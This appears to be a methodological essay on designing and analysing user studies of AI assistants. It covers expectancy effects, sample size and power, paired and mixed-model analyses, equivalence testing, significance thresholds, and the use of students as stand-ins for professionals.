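Researchers can measure expectancy effects by changing what they tell people about an assistant while keeping the assistant the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

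Before starting, people whose model was oversold rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 among people whose model was undersold. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. Only weaker models could be oversold, so the oversold group had worse models on average. This should have lowered its later ratings, which makes the remaining gap in its favour more convincing.

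The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and the description had no significant effect on it. The quality of people's work also didn't predict how their ratings changed. Their ratings of whether the model had met their expectations did predict this change, but the same people gave both ratings, so some correlation is unsurprising. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3, similar to the raters' agreement with each other). With such noisy grades, Morabito and colleagues could have missed a modest link between quality and ratings.

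Other experiments used a fake AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them expected to do better, and afterwards believed they had. Kloft and colleagues told some participants that their AI had made earlier users worse at telling letters apart, but these participants still expected it to help them.

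Higher expectations do not always carry over into later ratings. von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, but described it to them as ordinary, supported by predictive AI, or supported by AI with a body sensor. Expected performance was 3.6 out of 7 for the mouse described as ordinary and about 5.6 for both supposed AI versions. Workload, usability and measured performance did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss small effects. But in interviews, students described the predictive version as "smoother" and "faster". Clicking is familiar and gives instant feedback, so people may have been less likely to misjudge the help they got on the questionnaire than they would be with an essay.

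Answers to a direct question about preference seem especially easy to sway. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of identical tools, including chatbots and search engines, with one labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" one, while the label raised ratings of the search engine by at most 7.1%. If nearly everyone in a study prefers a new assistant to the old way of working, some of them may prefer it because it is new.

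### Remedies and their limits

Asking participants for a forecast before the task at least records what they expect. It works best in the units that the study measures, because researchers can then compare the answers with the actual scores. Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of 200 letters they expected to get right with and without the AI, then asked afterwards how many they thought they had got right. However, forecasts also draw attention to the comparison, and people may later stick to what they predicted. Using a separate group for the forecasts avoids this but requires more participants, and researchers can't tell how wrong each individual was.

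Ratings after each condition are better than one comparison at the end, because participants still remember the work they are rating. In a fixed-order study, these ratings have the same weakness as completion times, since lower workload ratings in the second half may come from practice.

The question should allow for every answer. For example, participants could be asked, "Compared with working alone, how did the assistant affect the time you needed?", with answers ranging from "much longer" to "much shorter" and "no difference" in the middle. Instructions should not call the assistant new or advanced. This removes a hint from the researchers, but participants still bring their own beliefs. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, those beliefs persisted even when participants were given an openly negative description.

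The interviewer should be someone who did not build the assistant, and should tell participants that. The results from Bangalore support this, since 47 of 50 students picked the better video when the interviewer did not claim either player as their own. Participants may still guess whose project it is, particularly in a small company or department.

Researchers can also ask what people would give up to keep the assistant. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. However, nobody had to pay, some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated salary, and employees may not personally gain from the extra work they produce. METR suggests making the choice real by removing access for a month with some probability.

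Real choices are stronger evidence of what people want, but not of how much time an assistant saves them. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's late-2025 experiment may have been right that it saved them hours. But in the short-task experiments, 54% of people used a chatbot to find a synonym for "enjoy", which can't have saved them much time.

### What self-reports are good for

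Only participants can say how tiring or frustrating the work was. They can also say where the assistant helped, for example in finding the right document but not in interpreting it. Becker and colleagues used developers' notes, interviews and screen recordings to look for causes of the slowdown. Participants' comments suggest explanations that researchers can check against recordings or in another experiment.

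Self-reports also help to predict who will adopt a tool. In Davis's original studies, perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with people's reported current use of a program and 0.85 with their expected use. Those outcomes were also self-reported, which probably strengthened the correlations. Yu and colleagues recorded actual use and found that people with a more favourable attitude to AI used the chatbot more. Self-reports can therefore help a firm decide how many licences to buy, even if they are a poor guide to how many hours the tool will save.

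Surveys are cheap and can cover kinds of work that nobody has tested in an experiment. Their results are more credible when researchers check some of the answers. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

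## Small samples and how to analyse them

Most user studies are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites figures for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, where the median user study had 20 participants and three quarters had 46 or fewer. Whether 20 people are enough depends on the size of the assistant's effect, how much results vary, and whether the people who do well alone also do well with the assistant.

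### What measuring people twice buys

Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose office workers' times on a task have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and an assistant saves 3 minutes, or half a standard deviation. A study that compares separate assisted and unaided groups needs about 64 people in each group to have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

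A within-subject study needs fewer, because someone who is slow by hand is often slow with the assistant too, and that slowness drops out when researchers subtract one time from the other. If the standard deviation of the times is σ and the correlation between a person's two times is r, the differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the resulting rule:

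people needed within-subject = people needed in separate groups × (1 − r)/2

The division by 2 reflects the fact that each person supplies two results, and the factor 1 − r reflects how consistent people are. For a saving of 3 minutes:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the differences | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 minutes | 65 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 minutes | 49 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 minutes | 34 |
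| 0.7 | 4.6 minutes | 21 |

These numbers are slightly higher than the rule gives because researchers running a small study also have to estimate the standard deviation from its data. With r = 0, 65 people complete 130 tasks, so the design reduces recruitment but not the total number of tasks. With r = 0.7, the total falls to 42 tasks. A study with 20 people has nearly 80% power if r is 0.7, but only about 41% if r is 0.25.

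*Bloom* (2025), a study of LLM-based support for changing behaviour, shows how much the required sample size depends on the type of comparison. The researchers calculated that to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need at least 90 people for a comparison within each person and 352 for a comparison between groups, but they had 54. They found large improvements within people and small differences between conditions, and acknowledged that they had too few participants to detect small or moderate differences between conditions. The within-person comparison needs fewer people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the LLM because it includes any period effect, meaning change that would have happened over that time anyway.

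### How consistent people are in practice

Kitchenham and colleagues calculated r for 35 crossover experiments in software engineering, with 930 participants. Depending on the method, the average was between 0.2 and 0.3, far below the 0.7 that earlier researchers had reported for people who take the same test twice. This low average also conflicts with the common belief that some programmers are consistently much better than others. Because r was also low in the larger experiments, small samples alone do not explain the result.

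Several things could explain a low r, the correlation between participants' results with the two techniques. Student volunteers with the same training may differ little in skill, and short laboratory tasks may be too easy to reveal differences. Participants may not have had enough practice with a new technique, or learning one technique may have interfered with the other. A technique also lowers r if it helps weaker participants more than stronger ones, as an AI assistant could easily do. Among the three financial analysts in the study by Botti and colleagues, the one who agreed least with the answer key when working by hand agreed most when using the chatbot interactively.

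Measurement error is another likely cause. If a score from one short task has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between two such scores is at most 0.5, even if people's skill never changes.

The experiments were not a random sample, most came from papers by members of the same research team, and none tested an AI assistant. Correlations also vary widely between kinds of work. In the study of scans for colon polyps, the correlation between radiologists' unaided and aided scores was 0.71 in the crossover format. But low correlations also occur outside software. The statistics blog Data Colada reports six before-and-after correlations, averaging 0.3, from a study of napping and racial bias.

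A small pilot gives an unreliable estimate of the correlation r. When Kitchenham and colleagues simulated samples of ten people with a true correlation of 0.25, 24% of the samples gave a negative estimate. Planning for a low r is safer, and reporting the observed value lets later researchers use it.

Researchers can also give each person more tasks. Suppose r is 0.25 for single tasks. Averaging four tasks in each condition halves the standard deviation of the differences, from 7.3 to 3.7 minutes, and reduces the number of people needed from 49 to 14. But this assumes that the assistant saves everyone the same amount of time. If the saving varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the study needs 22 people, and it would need at least 10 however many tasks each person did.

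### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose 12 people work both with and without an assistant. For the average difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 0.64 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. If the true average difference is only 0.3 standard deviations, the study can reach significance only by overestimating it more than twofold.

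If the differences in completion time have a standard deviation of 6 minutes and the true saving is 1.8 minutes, a significant result from a small study will typically show a saving of at least 3.8 minutes. About one study in six would get such a result. If researchers publish only those studies, readers will see consistently large savings, all of them overestimates. With 90 people, the threshold for significance falls to 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.3 minutes, and significant results overestimate the effect by only 10% to 15% on average.

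*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that effects in replications of social and behavioural research are typically less than half as large as in the original studies. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better evidence. Choosing a sample size based on a strikingly large effect in a small pilot would make the next study too small.

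Small studies can give convincing evidence of large effects. In the program verification study by Carreira and colleagues, 14 students scored 8.03 points higher out of 20 with ChatGPT. The width of the confidence interval implies that a difference of about 3.4 points would have been significant. The observed difference was more than twice that, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

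### Showing that two conditions are about equal

A non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small, so researchers need an equivalence test to show that an assistant makes little difference. They first choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then test whether they can rule out anything larger in either direction.

Suppose an employer would ignore any difference of less than 2 minutes. The researchers run one test against a saving of 2 minutes or more and another against a slowdown of 2 minutes or more, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Here the individual differences have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and positive numbers mean that the assistant was slower:

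| People | Average difference | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent within 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 minutes | −2.6 to 3.6 | Not shown |
| 120 | 0.5 minutes | −0.4 to 1.4 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.7 minutes | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes |

The study with 400 people finds a statistically significant slowdown and also shows that it is too small to matter. If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 80 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within this margin.

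The equivalence margin must be smaller than any difference that would matter for the decision. In the biology trial, 6.6% of people with the internet alone completed the core tasks, and the interval for the effect of LLMs ran from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. A margin of 10 points would make the two groups count as equivalent, even though a rise of 10 points would multiply the success rate by 2.5, which is too large an increase to treat as negligible when assessing biological risk.

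Often only one direction of change matters. A firm that wants to save time may need to know only that accuracy does not fall by more than, say, 3 percentage points. A non-inferiority test checks this, using just one of the two comparisons in an equivalence test.

### The paired t-test

The simplest analysis of a within-subject study is the paired t-test. Researchers calculate one difference for each person, then divide the average difference by its standard error:

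t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of people)

These are invented times, in minutes, for six office workers:

| Worker | By hand | With the assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 6 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 21 | 17 | 4 |

The savings have a standard deviation of 3.74 minutes, so t is 4/(3.74/√6), or 2.62. With six people, t must exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is only just significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 minutes, so the data are compatible with almost no saving or a very large one.

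If the researchers treated the two columns as separate groups, t would be only 1.31, because the differences between fast and slow workers would count as noise. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2017), in *Effect sizes and their variance for AB/BA crossover design studies*, note that 17 of the crossover papers reviewed by Vegas and colleagues did not account for differences between participants. The analyses in those papers lost the main advantage of testing people twice.

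One extreme value can change the result of a paired t-test. If the first worker had saved 26 minutes instead of 8, the average saving would rise to 7 minutes, but t would fall to 1.74 and the result would no longer be significant. Analysing log times reduces this problem.

Researchers should report the saving in minutes as well as in standard deviations, because there are several ways to standardise it. For example, suppose the saving is 3 minutes, the standard deviation between people is 6 minutes, and the correlation between each person's times with and without the assistant is 0.7. The effect size is 0.5 when the saving is divided by the standard deviation between people, and 0.65 when it is divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Madeyski and Kitchenham also describe an effect size based on the variation within each person, and this version gives 0.91. Only the first is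 directly comparable with results from separate groups.

### Many tasks from a few people

A paired t-test uses one average per person in each condition, but many studies record each task separately. A mixed-effects model can analyse all the records while keeping track of which ones belong together:

yᵢⱼ = α + (β + vᵢ) × AIᵢⱼ + uᵢ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the result of person i on task j, and AIᵢⱼ is 1 if that person had the assistant for it and 0 otherwise. The average effect of the assistant is β. The term uᵢ allows for some people being faster than others, wⱼ for some tasks being harder than others, and vᵢ for the assistant helping some people more than others. The remaining error is eᵢⱼ. Statisticians call u, v and w random effects because the model treats the people and tasks as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary.

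Suppose five people each do 20 tasks by hand and 20 with an assistant, which gives 200 records. A calculation that treats these records as independent may give a narrow confidence interval, but the study has still measured the assistant's effect on only five people. If two of them are unusually good at using it, another hundred tasks from the same five people won't correct for that.

The table is based on assumed standard deviations of 6 minutes for completion times across tasks and 3 minutes for the assistant's effect across people.

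| People | Tasks per person | Records | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | ±4.4 minutes |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | ±3.8 minutes |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | ±1.9 minutes |

Treating the 200 records from five people as independent would give an interval of about ±1.7 minutes, less than half as wide as it should be. Using ten times as many people would more than halve the width of the correct interval, even with the same total number of records, while using ten times as many tasks would barely narrow it.

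With so few people, a mixed model also gives an unreliable estimate of how much they vary. A paired t-test on the five people's average differences is simpler and more dependable. Researchers can also use a regression that adjusts for the small number of people. Nadgir and colleagues did this for their five evaluators, and the adjustment left only 3.7 degrees of freedom from 50 sessions.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) had 34 participants, who repeatedly chose between a personalised reply and an alternative. The study based its sample size on the number of people, not choices, and needed about 32 people to detect a medium-sized preference. Another part of the study was too small to compare conditions reliably, so the paper reports those results descriptively.

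If researchers want to generalise beyond the tasks they tested, the model above needs another term to let the effect vary between tasks, just as vᵢ lets it vary between people. In the Maastricht study, the chatbot raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on Luca's question and lowered it by 18 on another. Suppose its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight questions, the standard error of the average effect for questions of this kind cannot fall below 15/√8, or 5.3 points, however many students take part.

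Lakens recommends using simulation to estimate power for mixed models. Researchers generate artificial data with a known effect and plausible variation, run the planned analysis, and repeat this many times. The share of runs with a significant result is the estimated power. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulation to plan a study with three kinds of AI support and one condition without support. The study needed 340 participants for 82% power to detect a small interaction, in which the effect of AI support depends on other features of the task.

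The researchers had to recruit 551 people because they excluded 209. Of the 196 who failed an attention check, 130 were in the condition without AI support, perhaps because people in that condition were not used to reading text in that part of the screen. Recruiting more people restored the sample size, but uneven exclusions can still leave the groups with different kinds of people. Likewise, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that carryover causes in a crossover study.

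### Several outcomes and registered plans

A study that measures accuracy, time, workload and several ratings has many chances to produce a false positive. If an assistant has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Holm method corrects for running several significance tests. Researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For example, with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the smallest passes because it is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The next fails because it is above 0.05/2, or 0.025, so testing stops and only the first result is significant.

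In the biology trial, the confidence interval for the six-day advantage in cell culture implies a p-value of about 0.02, but Holm's method would require the smallest of the six p-values for time to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The result justifies testing cell culture again, but it isn't firm evidence that LLMs speed it up.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing one primary outcome in advance. But an assistant can make people faster and less accurate, so a single measure may not be enough. Researchers could instead define success as a significant time saving with an accuracy loss no larger than a set margin. Because the assistant must pass both tests, researchers don't need to correct for multiple testing. They need a larger sample, though, because two independent tests with 80% power each would both succeed only 64% of the time.

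Researchers also choose whom to exclude, how to handle unfinished tasks and which model to fit. If they decide after seeing the results, they may favour the options that produce a clear finding, even without meaning to. The guidelines cite a large study in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% closely matched its numbers.

Researchers can register a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data. The plan should specify the primary outcome, the exclusion rules, the exact analysis and when recruitment will stop. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant is particularly risky, because five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Stopping at a fixed number of eligible participants, as in the concept bottleneck study, avoids this problem.

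Registration helps only if researchers follow the plan or report where they departed from it. They can still explore the data, as long as they label the results as exploratory. With a registered plan, for instance, the researchers in the Maastricht study could still have run an additional analysis without the two problematic scenarios, while keeping the result for all eight as the main one.

### How strict the evidence should be

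*Principles and Guidelines* recommends p < 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and very large registered studies. It recommends the stricter threshold because early studies set precedents in a new field, researchers there have many ways to analyse their data, and decisions about deployment may depend on the results.

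The case for a stricter significance threshold is strongest when most of the effects researchers test for do not exist. Suppose they test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are true, with 80% power at both thresholds. At the 5% level, they get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 38% of their positive results are wrong. At the 0.5% level, they get only 5 false positives, so 6% are wrong.

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 while keeping power at 80% takes about 70% more participants. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, a within-subject study would need about 84 people instead of 49 if the correlation between participants' results with and without the assistant is 0.25, or 36 instead of 21 if it is 0.7.

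*Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) argues against a single lower significance threshold. A lower threshold requires larger original studies, which leave less money for replications when budgets are limited. Researchers may also rely more on groups that are easy to recruit. If significant results continue to get more attention, a stricter threshold also makes published effects more exaggerated. In the study with 12 people, the observed difference would have to be at least 1.01 standard deviations to be significant, instead of 0.64.

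Critics question the evidence that lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 improves replication. In a large psychology project, 49% of findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Some of that gap may exist because researchers adjusted their analyses until p fell just below 0.05. The difference between the two rates had a p-value of 0.015, which would be only suggestive under the proposed standard.

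Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. In their pilot, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and each participant could attempt it twice.

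| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The researchers argue that a yes-or-no test is not useful because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record what happens at each step, including the number and type of mistakes. They also think regulators currently need to understand how AI changes people's behaviour more than they need a single verdict.

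The researchers' observations support part of this argument. A few clear cases are enough to show that a type of error exists. While developing the study, they found that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. With o1, that problem seemed to disappear, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down. A developer could act on these details, which would not show up in a success rate.

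Descriptive statistics alone cannot show whether ChatGPT raised the success rate. The 40-percentage-point difference in first-attempt success has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −16 to 73 points. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are "consistent with" uplift, but they are also consistent with no effect or some reduction in success. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates do not measure what people could achieve without expert help. Variation between people is a good reason to recruit more of them and to keep using statistical inference, with the uncertainty reported.

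The researchers' suggested rule for sample size is also weak. It sets the size of the group with AI at about 1 divided by the chance that a malicious actor would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would have 100 people, which they suggest is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case of something that happens to 1% of people. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people. A single success also would not show that AI was responsible, because the person might have succeeded without it.

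The stricter threshold of 0.005 is also unsuitable for a pilot. With five people in each group, a standard exact test gives p = 0.008 even if everyone with ChatGPT succeeds and everyone without it fails, so no result could meet the threshold. A study of this size can help find problems and improve the procedure, but it can't establish whether an assistant works.

A fixed threshold is also a poor fit for hypotheses that differ in how likely they are to be true before the study. It is often quite likely that an assistant will change how long a task takes, so p < 0.05 may leave few false positives. If half of the hypotheses tested were true and the studies had 80% power, only about 6% of significant results would be false positives. A surprising claim, such as a benefit found only among left-handed users, needs much stronger evidence.

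The significance threshold should also depend on how harmful a false alarm or a missed effect would be, as Lakens and colleagues point out. A company advertising that its assistant doubles productivity should meet a strict threshold. A safety team testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen might accept more false alarms, because missing a real effect could be far worse. Researchers should choose and defend the threshold before they see the results, then report the effect and its confidence interval whether or not the result meets the threshold.

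Publishing every result would also make small studies more useful, because other researchers could combine them. Four studies with 12 people each, using the same tasks and the same assistant, would have 48 participants in total, one short of the 49 needed to detect a half-standard-deviation effect with r = 0.25. If researchers published only the significant results, the combined estimate would be more precise but still exaggerated.

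## Students and other convenient participants

Many researchers work at universities, where students are cheaper to recruit than lawyers or engineers. Combining small studies of students makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate for students. Whether an employer can rely on it depends on whether the differences between students and its staff change the assistant's effect on accuracy and completion time.

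### Performance and effect

Students may do a task worse than professionals and still gain as much from an assistant. They may also do it equally well and gain more or less. These invented percentages of correct answers show both cases:

| Task | Participants | Alone | With the assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook questions | Students | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Handbook questions | Professionals | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
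| Spreadsheet errors | Students | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Spreadsheet errors | Professionals | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

Students score far below professionals on the handbook questions, but a study of students would estimate the professionals' gain from the assistant correctly. On the spreadsheet task, the two groups score the same without the assistant, yet a study of students would overstate the professionals' gain fourfold. Researchers who compare only unaided scores have therefore not checked what matters most, which is whether the assistant helps students as much as it helps professionals.

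*Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals* (Falessi, Juristo and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments from the 1990s on finding faults in software requirements. A more structured method of reading raised the detection rate from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals. Students found more faults with either method, but the gains were almost the same, at 16 and 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the professionals' rate rose by 81% and the students' by 46%. Researchers who say that an effect carries over from students to professionals should specify whether they mean points, minutes or proportions.

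### Students and professionals in software engineering

Software engineering researchers have debated the use of students as participants since long before AI assistants. Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen counted 1,752 participants in experiments from then-recent volumes of three journals, and only 139 (8%) were professionals. Their count appears in a 2018 set of commentaries by Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues responding to Falessi and colleagues.

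*Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?* (Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo, 2015) compared students with professionals on test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code being tested. The two groups wrote code of similar quality when the method was new to both, though professionals working in their usual way produced larger but less complex blocks of code than students did.

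This result offers only limited reassurance for studies of AI assistants. An assistant may be new to both students and professionals, but professionals have practised the unaided work for years. If the two groups perform alike with the assistant but differently without it, the assistant must affect them differently.

Something similar may have happened in a set of 12 experiments with 411 participants. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) compared test-driven development with writing tests after the code. Newcomers to test-driven development did slightly worse with it overall, though not significantly so, and quality fell more among professionals than among students. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may have resisted the change or been less motivated, or that their quality may have had further to fall because their work was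 better with the familiar method.

The direction of an effect sometimes depends on skill. Sjøberg and Bergersen describe an earlier experiment in which working in pairs helped junior programmers but hurt senior ones. In another, standard design solutions mostly hurt students and mostly helped the most experienced professionals. In both cases, a study with only students would have led to the wrong recommendation for senior staff.

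Professionals do not always perform better than students, either. Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, compared 62 Italian students with 42 professionals who fixed bugs in the same Pac-Man program without AI. Students fixed 55% of their bugs and professionals 28%. However, students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes, while professionals had six to fix in 45 minutes and were interrupted three times. The gap is smaller in the number of bugs fixed, about 2.2 per student and 1.7 per professional. The students had also trained for the task, were in their fifth session of the study and earned bonus marks, whereas the professionals received no reward. Because of these differences, the comparison reveals little about students and professionals in general. It also cannot show whether the two groups would gain equally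 from a new tool or method, because nobody tried one.

### Who gains more from an AI assistant

In several experiments with AI, weaker participants gained the most. *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises one at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 people wrote Python programs over six weeks. Those with an assistant finished 42.3% faster on average, and less proficient Python programmers benefited most. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2024) reports that Choi and Schwarcz found a similar pattern when 48 undergraduates and law students took exams with an LLM. The LLM helped low performers more than high performers, and helped more on multiple-choice questions than on complex essays. Choi and Schwarcz suggested it might even hurt the strongest students.

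The earlier studies partly fit this pattern. The financial analyst who knew most about banking gained least from the chatbot, and the slowdown in METR's first trial was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experienced. By contrast, in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), ten undergraduates who added features to an unfamiliar program finished 35% faster with Copilot. But METR's developers also had different tools and tasks, so experience is only one possible reason for the difference.

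Few researchers have compared students and professionals directly. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) notes that most findings about experience and AI-assisted programming come from separate studies of professionals or students. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* included both undergraduates and graduate students and found that the two groups had similar physiological responses to AI. However, the researchers point out that these groups differ much less in experience than novices and professionals do.

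Weaker participants may also gain more because they use the assistant more. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) cites evidence that lower-performing students rely more heavily on AI. In that case, the effect of access would differ by skill even if each use helped everyone equally.

Differences in effect between beginners and experts are hard to measure. Suppose an assistant saves beginners 8 minutes and experts 2, and a study includes equal numbers of each. The average saving is 5 minutes. If its standard error is 1.5 minutes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8. Each half of the sample gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.1 minutes (1.5 × √2), so the difference between the halves has a standard error of 3 minutes. The interval for the 6-minute difference runs from about 0 to 12. To estimate the difference as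 precisely as the average, researchers would need four times as many people.

Studies also need a good measure of participants' skill. Sjøberg and Bergersen report that experience correlated only about 0.3 with performance across their studies, and they recommend a short skill test before the experiment. This test should be separate from the unaided task used to calculate the gain from using the assistant, or regression to the mean will make weak participants appear to improve most.

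If researchers have reliable estimates for each skill level, they can adjust the average for a different population. Suppose beginners save 8 minutes and everyone else saves 2. In a class where 80% are beginners, students save an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 minutes. In a firm where 20% are beginners, the average would be 3.2 minutes. This assumes that beginners at the firm gain as much as beginners in the class, which researchers cannot confirm by studying only students.

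### Problems in the classroom

When the researcher also marks the course, students may use the assistant because they think they should. One of the researchers working with Falessi observed that students followed instructions more closely than professionals did, and suggested that exam habits and the teacher's unspoken authority might explain it. But when Falessi and colleagues surveyed 27 experts, no more than half of those with an opinion agreed that professionals are more likely to depart from the assigned method. If students do comply more, a study of a class will overestimate how often employees would use an optional tool. A colleague who has no role in marking can recruit the students and keep their names from the lecturer until the marks are final.

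Classmates also talk to each other. Suppose students with an assistant get 80% of answers right and unaided students would get 60%. If the unaided students copy a quarter of their answers from aided classmates, their score rises to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65%, and the measured gain falls from 20 points to 15. Students may also describe the tasks to friends who take part later, which can improve the results of later sessions in either condition.

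The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested keeping the groups apart, blocking AI sites, or lending participants laptops with restricted access. They also suggested letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Researchers should still report results for all participants in the groups they were assigned to, because the people who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest.

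Low motivation can change the effect of the assistant as well as the scores. A student who wants to leave early may paste in the question and copy the reply, while an employee who is responsible for the result would check the reply. Copying makes the assistant look better when it is usually right and worse when it is often wrong. Rewards help only if they are the same in both conditions. The B-Method students' rewards differed, because only their unaided work counted towards their mark. Large rewards also give unaided participants a reason to cheat.

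Many students know ChatGPT well but the task poorly, while the reverse may be true of experienced employees. The students may write better prompts but miss errors that the employees would notice at once. A study of such students is therefore weak evidence of how much the employees would gain, even if both groups have the same average score.

### Law students and highlighted complaints

Nielsen and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistance on 206 students from nine US law schools between January and April 2022. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about the facts and arguments. The researchers randomly assigned students to read the text with no AI assistance, with a one-sentence AI summary, with AI highlighting, or with both. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary. The software came from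 Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the researchers and already used it commercially.

Students with the plain text took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with highlighting took 941, or 30% less. The summary alone saved no detectable time. Students with both features were slower than those with highlighting alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

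The time saving is fairly convincing, but the researchers had not registered a prediction about which group would be fastest. Four groups allow six comparisons, and the p-value of about 0.01 for highlighting against plain text is borderline after correcting for all six.

The claim that quality did not suffer is less certain. Nielsen and colleagues counted accuracy as equivalent if the difference was within half a standard deviation, or about 7 percentage points, but a law firm might care about a much smaller fall. They also chose only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Only 58 of the 100 available complaints met this standard, so the students worked with better summaries than the software would typically produce.

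Earlier experiments found that law students and judges behave differently on legal tasks. Nielsen and colleagues reply that those tasks called for a verdict, whereas theirs mostly involved finding facts, a job that firms often give to junior staff. This is a good reason to expect similar results among new lawyers, but the study included no lawyers and so didn't test this. Students could also take as long as they liked, while lawyers often work under pressure.

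Other convenient participants may be even less suitable. The researchers first tried to run pilots with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Even when pay depended on performance, the workers finished very quickly, barely scrolled through the documents and got many answers wrong. An assistant might have raised such low scores considerably, but a law firm would have learned almost nothing from the gain.

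### When students are the right participants

Students are the right participants for questions about students. The Copilot experiment with ten undergraduates was about how computing students program, and the Maastricht chatbot was for students with questions about their projects. The Dafny students were learning the language, so they were suitable for testing whether ChatGPT helps learners.

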